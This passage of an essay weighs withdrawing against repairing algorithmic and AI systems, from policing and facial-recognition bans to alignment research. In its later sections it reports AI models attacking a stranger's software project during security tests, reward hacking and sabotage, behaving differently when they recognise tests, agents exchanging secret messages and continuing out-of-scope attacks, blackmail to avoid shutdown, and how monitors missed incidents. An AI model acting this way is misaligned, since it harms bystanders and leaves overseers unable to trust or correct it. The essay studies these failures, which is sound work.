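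| Visibility | Criticism spreads in the press or online | The owner settles complaints in private |
| Law | Legislators ban that kind of system | Critics must argue from older laws in court |

Arkansas had most of the disadvantages, and its first algorithm lasted three years. Lawyers in a similar case in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before settling. Publicity could end a system much faster than a lawsuit. Oregon decided to stop a trial of a child-welfare program two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, although the trial had been running for four years.

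Early notice can prevent the harm. When Missouri proposed a formula for home care, legal-aid groups and outside researchers worked with nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients and estimate how the formula would affect them. The state dropped the formula before using it. Pittsburgh, by contrast, had been testing predictive policing for more than a year before residents heard of it.

Audits have also helped get systems withdrawn. Many organisations cited the Gender Shades study when they suspended the sale or use of facial recognition. This is evidence against the strongest version of the entrenchment argument, because the study led some companies to repair their products but also gave others a reason to stop.

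Owners withdrew most of the systems by choice, and few explained why. They also rarely reviewed what the systems had already done. Employers did not reread the applications a program had rejected, for instance, and Oregon did not reopen the child-welfare cases it had closed. After protests in 2020, however, British exam boards replaced the grades an algorithm had assigned with teachers' assessments. This worked because the assessments already existed and the boards could still change the results.

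### Withdrawals that nobody campaigned for

Campaigns cause only some withdrawals. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) looked for withdrawals whatever their cause. They searched the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI incidents and controversies that held 2,109 entries in October 2025, for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped". This produced 143 possible withdrawals. They rejected 52 because the entry did not concern an AI system, or because the owner had only altered the system or had brought it back. In 77 of the remaining 91 cases (85 per cent), the owner withdrew the system after putting it into use.

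They also surveyed 28 people who commission, build or oversee AI systems, and who described 12 withdrawn projects. A case could have several causes.

| Cause | 91 public cases | 12 survey cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from people outside the team | 48 | 6 |
| Legal concerns | 38 | 1 |
| Technical problems in development | 26 | 11 |
| Too little money, staff or computing power | 4 | 6 |
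| Priorities or politics inside the organisation | 3 | 8 |

Some of the paper's public figures are inconsistent. One of its tables attributes 10 cases, not 3, to organisational causes, but the contrast between the columns is far too large for this discrepancy to matter.

Much of the contrast comes from how the researchers found each case. People add an incident to a public database because somebody objected to it, so ethical complaints are bound to dominate, and most of the systems will already be in use. When a company drops a half-built model for lack of good data, it doesn't make the news. The survey included cases like that, but its sample of 28 volunteers from professional networks can't show how common each cause is.

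Selection also affects Johnson and colleagues' results. They needed enough public documents to reconstruct each campaign, so they mostly studied campaigns that had attracted attention. With few obscure campaigns for comparison, it's hard to say how much publicity helps. They also counted a product as withdrawn if a single customer dropped it, even if dozens of others kept it. So 24 out of 40 isn't the success rate of campaigns, just as 91 out of 2,109 isn't the share of harmful systems that owners withdraw. Chappidi and Singh removed the systems that came back, so their figures can't be used to estimate how often withdrawal lasts.

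The survey suggests why some systems return. Several practitioners expected their organisation to revisit a project when it had more time or staff. Three said their organisation had realised that it was cheaper or easier to get the system from someone else. In those cases, another company's AI took the place of the organisation's own.

Chappidi and Singh recommend using cost to influence developers, by making them consider the price of good data, maintenance and possible lawsuits before they start. When Stanford University took down Alpaca, a language model that critics said spread misinformation, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it online. Cost may well persuade managers who are not moved by ethical arguments. But when prices fall, an owner who gave up a system only because of its price no longer has a reason to stay away from it.

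### Orders to delete a model

An owner can stop using a model and still keep a copy. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has sometimes prevented this by ordering companies to delete models. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes then-commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter's reasoning that a company should not profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm it developed with that data.

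According to the FTC, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores without reasonable measures to protect customers. In a settlement announced in December 2023, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for security. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and tell outside companies to do the same. If it used other biometric systems, it had to add safeguards, and stop using them if it could not control the risks. The settlement combined a temporary withdrawal with reformist conditions.

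Deletion is harder to reverse than a promise to stop, but it punishes a company for how it got its data, so a rival that collected similar pictures lawfully could train the same kind of model. Someone who objects to shops scanning customers' faces at all would need a different law.

The remedy also depends on who runs the agency. Deletion orders were common under Lina Khan, the FTC's previous chair, according to Law360. In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group over their handling of users' data, without requiring any deletion. Even so, Clarifai, which had held about 3 million photographs of OkCupid users since 2014, told the FTC in April that it had deleted them and the facial-recognition models it had trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user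 photos* (2026).

### The EU ban on nudification apps

A ban can apply to every owner at once. The bans in Johnson and colleagues' cases all restricted the use of a technology, not its development, unlike proposals to halt frontier AI. The European Union has gone a little further with "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned companies from selling such systems as well as using them.

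*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text of the ban, which covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. A companion clause covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Earlier EU rules mostly treated these images as a problem of content, privacy and transparency, as Euronews (2026) explains, and no single law prohibited making them.

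According to the summary in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), a provider breaks the new rule by selling a system whose purpose is to make such images, or by selling any system without reasonable measures to prevent them. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives abuse detection as one example of a suitable measure.

The law thus abolishes one class of systems and requires developers to repair another. An app for undressing strangers in photos has no legitimate purpose, so there is no reason to repair it. A general image generator has many other uses, and its developer may keep it on the market if it blocks this one. I expect most workable bans to need both parts, since people who lose the specialised app can otherwise turn to a general generator.

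Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December, the first day of the ban, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, seemed to have gone. The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. These figures come from research that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned to press for enforcement.

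One day is too short a time to judge a ban. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. Researchers can use the October figure as a baseline. If EU visits fall much faster than visits from elsewhere over the coming year, the ban is probably working. Researchers would also have to check whether users had moved to new sites, to general image generators or to models they can run on their own computers, and whether fewer victims were reporting fake images.

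### Whether withdrawals last

San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Austin did the same in 2020. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in both cities had got around the bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them. San Francisco's police had made at least five such requests, none of which produced a match. Austin's police had received the results of at least 13 searches. A San Francisco police spokesman said the requests broke the city's rules, but the department faced no penalty.

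Eighteen known searches over several years is a small number for two large cities, though officers may have made others that left no record. The reversal was bigger in New Orleans, where the council banned facial recognition in 2020 and voted in 2022 to let police use it again for violent crimes. In 2025 the Post reported that officers had also received live alerts from a private camera network for about two years, outside the limits the council had set.

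After the bans, police in these cities relied partly on another agency's program and partly on ordinary detective work. No one knows whether the bans reduced harm. Only about nine wrongful arrests from face matching have been documented in the whole country, too few for any single city to show a decline. A better measure would be the number of innocent people police questioned because of a match, but police forces seldom publish it.

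Los Angeles gave up predictive policing in two steps. In 2019 its police ended a programme that scored individuals, and in 2020 they stopped using PredPol, which used past crime reports to predict where the next crimes would occur. Campaigners had opposed both for years, but the police chief attributed the end of PredPol to pandemic budget pressures. The department replaced both with a strategy called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing. The Guardian reported in 2021 that it shared many of the old programmes' flaws.

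PredPol continued to operate elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues report that it had contracts with dozens of American cities, many of them previously undisclosed. A month after Los Angeles dropped the program, the company renamed itself Geolitica. It stopped advertising itself as "The Predictive Policing Company", and its new slogan promised "Data-Driven Community Policing". SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and has kept versions of the prediction software running.

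There is little evidence on whether residents of Los Angeles were better off after the programmes ended. The police department's inspector general found in 2019 that its records were too inconsistent to show whether the programmes reduced crime. The same inconsistencies make it hard to tell whether ending the programmes reduced unnecessary stops. The case is better evidence that a campaign can end a contract without changing how a department decides where to send its officers.

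OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o failed for a different reason: many users wanted the model back. GPT-4o had long been ChatGPT's default model, and critics said it flattered users and encouraged delusions in some of them. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, including some who had come to treat GPT-4o as a companion, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. In November 2025, families and users filed lawsuits blaming the model for suicides and psychological breakdowns.

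OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That figure was low partly because most users no longer had access to the model, and given ChatGPT's size it still meant hundreds of thousands of people. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface at that point.

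Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products are withdrawn fastest, because customers notice problems and can complain. But customers also got the withdrawal of GPT-4o reversed by complaining. People who enjoy a system may not recognise that it is harming them, or may accept the risk, and those who are harmed may be a small minority of users.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with its newer models, and in this case there is at least some evidence on harm. In October 2025 the company asked mental-health clinicians to compare answers in difficult conversations, including ones about suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence on the chatbot. An updated GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. But OpenAI was testing its own products, and the comparison measured the models' answers, which may not reflect what happened to the people who read them. It also left out the distress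 of users who felt they had lost a companion.

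## Alignment methods as repair, and whether the repairs hold

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o and moved its users to newer models, it withdrew one version of ChatGPT to repair the product. Most alignment work follows this pattern. When a model behaves badly, developers usually train the next one to behave better rather than give up that kind of model. They measure a fault, change the system and measure again, in much the same cycle that auditors used on face-classification programs.

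For a language model the cycle has five steps, and each depends on an assumption.

| Step | What developers do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Write principles, or ask people which of two answers they prefer | People can state what they want well enough to train on it |
| Train towards it | Reward answers and actions that match the target | The model learns the target, not something else that happens to score well |
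| Evaluate | Test the model in conversations and staged tasks | The model behaves in use as it does in tests |
| Correct failures | Retrain the model, or filter what it learns from | The correction reaches the cause, lasts, and breaks nothing else |
| Watch the deployed system | Scan records of the model's actions and block some of them | Monitors notice a failure in time, and someone acts |

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define a value. Most rely on preferences instead, often a person's choice between two answers. Like cost in the hospital risk score, preferences can be a misleading measure, since people may prefer an answer because it flatters them. The sample probably exaggerates the pattern, because the researchers found the papers by following citations from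 four well-known ones, three of which are about training on human feedback.

Training rewards a model for its outputs, so it can leave the causes of bad behaviour in place. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) compares this to a city without property rights or traffic laws, where police officers have to judge every encounter. That kind of supervision gets harder when a model takes thousands of steps on its own. Chai proposes dividing a system into parts that compete for computing resources, so that a part is worse off if it misbehaves. The proposal is theoretical, and it is still a repair, though of a different kind, because Chai expects people to oversee the result.

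UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers testing for alignment a much harder scientific problem than testing for ability. Evaluators can find out whether a model can solve an equation by giving it one, but to learn whether it will misbehave, they have to predict what it will do when it has a real opportunity. Software has the advantage over people that an auditor can repeat a test exactly, but this helps less with a language model, which may recognise the test and behave differently in it.

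Monitoring can fail simply by being late. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of one of its Claude models had broken into outside systems during a test in January.

### Großmann's objection

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (2026), by Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that better engineering will not make these assumptions safe in general. Großmann claims that nobody can define alignment well, that nobody can guarantee it even after choosing a definition, and that achieving it would still not make society safe.

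Developers have to define the target of alignment in advance, because "misalignment" explains nothing if it covers every harmful result. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. It would have been doing what its makers wanted, even if transformers caused harm decades later. But people disagree about what the target should be, their behaviour gives incomplete evidence of what they want, and their values change. AI may itself change those values, for example by making people more willing to let machines act for them.

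One reply, which Großmann attributes to Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, is to align AI with principles produced by a fair process, so that nobody has to find the one correct set of values. Großmann answers that developers would then have to define a fair process.

Großmann is right about broad targets such as "human values". A company that claims to have met such a target should explain whose values it chose and how. But many targets are much narrower, and few people dispute them. For example, developers don't need a theory of value to say that a model should not attack a stranger's software project during a security exercise. Großmann accepts that developers can specify narrow targets like this one, so his argument about definition limits what they can claim, but it does not make their work pointless.

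Großmann's case against guarantees draws on computer science. Even checking simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. For programs in general, many such questions are undecidable, meaning no method can answer them correctly in every case. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Ayushi Agarwal that applies these ideas to alignment and also shows that a finite number of observations cannot, in general, certify how a system will behave when the range of possible inputs is unlimited.

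These theorems describe the worst case. No procedure can tell whether every possible program will eventually stop, yet programmers routinely prove that a particular program will. Airlines schedule their crews even though the general scheduling problem is NP-hard. Similarly, engineers may still be able to make a particular AI system safe enough even if no procedure can certify every system, especially if that system can take only a few approved actions. Großmann concedes this. But this point helps least with general-purpose agents, the models that matter most, because they accept almost any input and can run programs of their own.

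Developers don't claim to have a certificate either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from likelihoods, for instance that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. It also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The practical dispute is therefore over how low the risk has to be and whether anyone can estimate it well. In September 2026, incidents during security tests led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low in its *System Card* (2026) for two new models.

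Großmann's argument about scale does not depend on worst cases. If a model fails once in a million uses, it will fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. Whether that is acceptable depends on what each failure does, since 1,000 rude answers do much less harm than 1,000 break-ins. Adding a monitor that catches 99 per cent of the failures would let only about ten through. But that calculation assumes that the monitor misses serious failures no more often than trivial ones, and that whatever makes the model fail does not also make the monitor miss the failure.

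Großmann also doubts that a well-behaved model is enough. He describes a study of predictive policing in which a program sends more officers to a district, the officers record more crime there, and the program then sends still more officers. This can happen even when the officers record crime accurately. AI can also make it so easy to file applications or comments that an institution designed for filings that took human effort can't handle the volume, even though each filing is harmless.

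Groups of models raise a similar problem. In an experiment that Großmann cites, researchers built organisations of agents from models trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The organisations met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. Großmann concludes that alignment "does not compose", so developers have to establish it again for each group. He admits that none of the studies he cites showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

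A reformist can accept nearly all of this, because it calls for more repair at the level of groups and institutions. Großmann recommends continuous monitoring, restrictions on some uses, and clear responsibility for whoever deploys an agent, and he says alignment research remains valuable. An abolitionist who wants to use his paper must add the premise that people should not tolerate a powerful system that nobody can certify. How reasonable this premise is depends partly on how well corrections have lasted.

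### Removing knowledge and never teaching it

A developer who doesn't want a model to help with biological weapons has two main options. One is to train the model on everything and suppress the dangerous knowledge afterwards. The other is to keep that knowledge out of the training data.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues compared these options in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They built a filter to remove text related to biological threats and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then tested how well the safeguard lasted by training the models further on the kind of text the filter had removed.

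Methods that suppress knowledge after training had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of such retraining. The filtered models substantially resisted it through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). This was more than ten times better than existing methods, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models probably resisted longer because they had to learn the material from the beginning, while suppression discourages a model from using knowledge it still has.

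The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on the same approach in downloadable protein models, which learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. It found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against further training. One good result with language models is therefore not enough to assume that filtering will last in other kinds of model.

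Filtering is also better at removing knowledge than at preventing bad behavior. A developer can find and remove documents about dangerous pathogens, but no set of documents teaches a model to pursue a task too aggressively. Where filtering works, it resembles what Mathiesen called a negative reform, because it removes something from the system, while other methods add safeguards. An abolitionist could support it for that reason, even while opposing the rest of the model.

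### Misbehaviour that spreads from a narrow lesson

Training that introduces a fault in one area can also cause misaligned behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. In their 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, they report that the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

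The broader misbehaviour did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, so the code alone did not cause it. The model seems to have generalised from the deception in the first set of examples, which means developers can't predict the effect of training data just by checking its subject.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced the misalignment to patterns of internal activity associated with malicious characters. Retraining on a few hundred harmless examples quickly restored good behaviour. This is strong evidence for the reformist view, since the researchers found a cause, could measure it inside the model, and had a remedy that needed little data. But they had created the fault deliberately and knew what they were looking for.

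A fault closer to ordinary practice was harder to remove. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding exercises that Anthropic actually used. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and tried to sabotage work, including code for the researchers' own project.

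The researchers then applied standard safety training, which uses conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved as an agent on practical tasks. Three other measures were effective: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during the exercises that cheating was acceptable there, which stopped the model from generalising to worse behaviour.

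An evaluator who tested only conversations would have wrongly concluded that the first correction worked. Developers can reduce this risk by testing a repaired model in settings unlike the ones they used to repair it, but they can only test settings they think of.

### The July 2026 test incident

In July 2026, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world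 harm followed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

The model's reasoning had described the maintainer as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. During a long task, a model works partly from a summary of its progress. The researchers added up to 16 details to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access.

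Once the researchers had added about four details, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even when they added all 16 details. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in circumstances where they acknowledged the harm when asked directly. Opus 5.5, the newest Claude model in the comparison, did not attack.

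MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar gap between conversations and practical tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's alignment training carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't confirm this without details of the training.

To find out how common the behaviour was, they built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them, each between 200 and 500 times. Every scenario gave the model a security challenge with a stated target, and they recorded whether the model attacked someone else. The table lists each company's models roughly from oldest to newest. The last column gives the main reason, taken from a model's written reasoning, for not going through with an attack.

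| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |
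| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because an attack was out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties. A more able model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might have attacked, and OpenAI's later models did. For Opus 5.5, by a standard statistical rule, no attacks in 300 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 per cent, and perhaps more here, because the researchers ran each scenario three times.

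Anthropic's own tests also showed an improvement, but a smaller one. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which its models had reached real systems during security exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. In the worst, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. When Anthropic recreated that situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

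In UK AISI's scenarios, the behaviour appears almost eliminated in those two models, while in Anthropic's simulation it appears less than half as common as before. The tests use different scenarios and count different things as harmful, so neither figure is simply wrong. But a buyer who saw only one figure would be misled about how well the repair had worked.

### Why the improvement can be read either way

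The newer Claude models attacked less, but their written reasoning also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5's reasoning did so in only 2 per cent of the runs that Järviniemi and colleagues checked. Better training may have made the newer models safer, or they may have behaved well because they recognised what the test was for. Both explanations predict a low attack rate in the test, but only the first gives a reason to expect good behaviour outside it.

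A different suspicion, that the surroundings are fake, can distort results in the opposite direction by making a model attack more readily than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, so its attack rate of 32 per cent may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person while its reasoning described that person as simulated, so evaluators can't dismiss an attack just because the model seemed to think it was harmless.

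A rough calculation suggests that at least part of Opus 5's improvement over Mythos 5 was real unless it recognised almost every test as a test. Suppose that Opus 5 was no safer than Mythos 5, and attacked in 60 per cent of the runs in which it did not recognise the test but in none of the others. It would have had to recognise the test in more than 98 per cent of runs to bring its overall attack rate down to 1 per cent. If it had recognised the test in only 80 per cent of runs, the rate would have been 12 per cent.

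Nobody can be sure how often that happened, because a model may recognise a test without showing it in its written reasoning. Anthropic therefore also examines models' internal activity during its audits. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the company's figures for how often test awareness shaped a substantive choice. It did so in 32 per cent of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.2. These figures are far below 98 per cent, but they come from different tests, and a staged security exercise may be easier to recognise.

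There is also direct evidence for the training explanation. Anthropic found that its models tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue a task. When it added more alignment exercises to a model's training, this biased reasoning became less common on an evaluation not used in training. That is better evidence than a comparison of two finished models, which differ in many ways. But the outcome was still a test score, and Anthropic offers the training explanation for its newest models only as a hypothesis. Järviniemi and colleagues are not confident that better alignment explains the fall in attacks.

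Evaluators could learn more by varying how aware a model is that it is being tested and checking whether its behavior changes. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect. If a model behaved equally well with and without test awareness, the reformist explanation would be much more convincing.

### Agents in groups

Nearly all these tests examine one model at a time, although companies increasingly run agents in teams. According to an investigation that Großmann quotes, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, one agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope but cited other agents' participation as a reason to continue. Bad conduct may therefore spread from one agent to another, though one incident can't show how often this happens.

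Experiments that Großmann cites also found that groups can go wrong in ways that testing one agent would not reveal. In one, private communication could lead agents to pursue conflicting goals, even though they shared a cooperative goal and nobody had told them to collude. The conflicting goals made the group perform worse, but agents that talked about colluding did not always do it. In another, researchers substantially altered a group's decisions by changing only the order in which the agents interacted.

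All this supports Großmann's conclusion that developers have to test groups separately from individual agents. The Hugging Face case is weaker support for his claim that fully aligned agents can form a misaligned group, because an agent that joins an attack after recognising it as out of scope was not fully aligned. Either way, a developer who tests each agent alone could miss misbehaviour that appears only in a group. A reformist would respond by testing groups and training agents to resist bad examples.

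### How each side reads the record

Reformists can argue that the cycle is working. In July 2026 Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, saying Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. On that account, the remedy was to seal test environments better. After investigating further, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and their conduct reckless, so it also had to change their training. Later models did better in tests by Anthropic and UK AISI. Anthropic also built new monitors that block actions as they happen, and these caught the behaviour reliably in its own tests.

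Anthropic was also more willing to act than the British police chiefs who reversed a correction to their face-matching program. It searched about 481 million records for similar cases, published the worst one in full, and let the outside evaluator METR investigate. It had good reason to act, since customers don't want an agent that attacks strangers. Companies may be less eager to repair a fault that makes a product more useful or popular, as flattery did for GPT-4o.

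Future improvements may be harder to interpret because Anthropic has added tests based on these incidents to its pre-release checks. Adding them is sensible, but a company can improve on a known test without improving equally on everything the test is meant to represent. The second audit of face-classification programs had the same problem because it reused the photographs from the first.

Abolitionists can reply that developers are patching the products of a process that nobody can certify. Anthropic did not find a root cause of the biased reasoning, and its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. Its monitors for reviewing records after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Shared mistakes like this make several safeguards less reliable than they appear. The attack rates of OpenAI's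 models also rose from one version to the next in UK AISI's scenarios.

New kinds of failure also keep turning up. In 2025 researchers described experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. A year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) added cases of models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. Case studies like these show that a failure can occur but not how often, and researchers who look harder will find more. But the cases make it difficult to argue that developers are working through a short list of faults.

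Alignment can also help entrench AI, whether or not it speeds up AI development, because institutions may adopt a system based on an unverified claim that it is aligned. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method aligns them with human values, a claim nobody had independently evaluated.

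The reformists have better evidence about particular faults. Researchers have reversed emergent misalignment, filtering has kept some dangerous knowledge out of language models, and the newer Claude models are probably less inclined to attack bystanders. The abolitionists have the stronger case about the process as a whole, because models increasingly recognise the tests that would show it to be reliable. This matters less for a model that drafts letters for someone to check, which can have a fault without much damage, than for an agent with access to other people's computers, which may cause harm before anyone notices.

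The most dependable remedy for the test incidents was to limit what the models could reach. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. An abolitionist could count such a limit as a non-reformist reform, since it restricts what a system can reach whether or not anyone has corrected the model. The limit is easy to impose on a test but much harder to impose on a product that customers buy so that it can use the internet for them.

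## Arguments for halting advanced AI, and how they differ from abolition

Supporters of a halt want to stop companies from building more capable AI systems, whereas measures such as cutting off a model's internet access restrain existing ones. Supporters of a halt can sound like abolitionists and sometimes campaign alongside critics of AI's present harms, but most of them fear what future AI will do.

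### MIRI's argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky realised that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and the institute began working on that instead. By 2020 its leaders doubted that the work would succeed in time. MIRI now wants the world to "stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved alignment.

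The demand rests on five premises:

1. Companies may soon build superintelligence, which MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines as AI that can substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities, including science and war. MIRI would not be surprised if this took two years or five, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty.
2. Developers do not understand the systems they build, because training produces huge neural networks automatically.
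3. At the present rate, researchers will not solve alignment before companies build superintelligence.
4. If anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe, according to MIRI (2026). Unless governments respond aggressively and soon, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent.
5. Milder policies leave too much risk. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) summarises a comparison of four ways to govern AI, in which only a global halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophic harm.

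The fourth premise is the most disputed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend it by arguing that developers could not correct a superintelligence's faults and test it again. An AI whose goals differed from ours would have reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, and it would succeed if it were far more capable than humanity. Developers would therefore have to get the first such system right after practising only on weaker ones.

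Recent incidents give some support to the second and third premises. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages while breaking the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. In Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking, safety training corrected a model's behaviour in conversations, but the model still misbehaved on practical tasks, so developers could easily have overestimated the repair. Neither case is much evidence about extinction, because people were still able to step in. The figure of 90 per cent is a judgement that nobody can check against past cases of superintelligence.

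A much lower chance of extinction could still justify a halt, depending on how many people would die because of the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. A 5 per cent chance of extinction is an expected loss of 400 million people now alive, so eliminating it would justify about 13 years of delay. Eliminating a 0.1 per cent chance would justify only about three months. This calculation favours a halt by assuming that the delay would eliminate the risk, when it might only postpone it. But it leaves out future generations, and including them would greatly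 increase the expected loss from extinction.

### What would end a halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Under these conditions the public could reject a superintelligence that every expert considered safe, whereas MIRI's condition is purely technical.

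US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear safety rules and a process for reviewing models. In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose that this agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown, from other systems. A company that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years.

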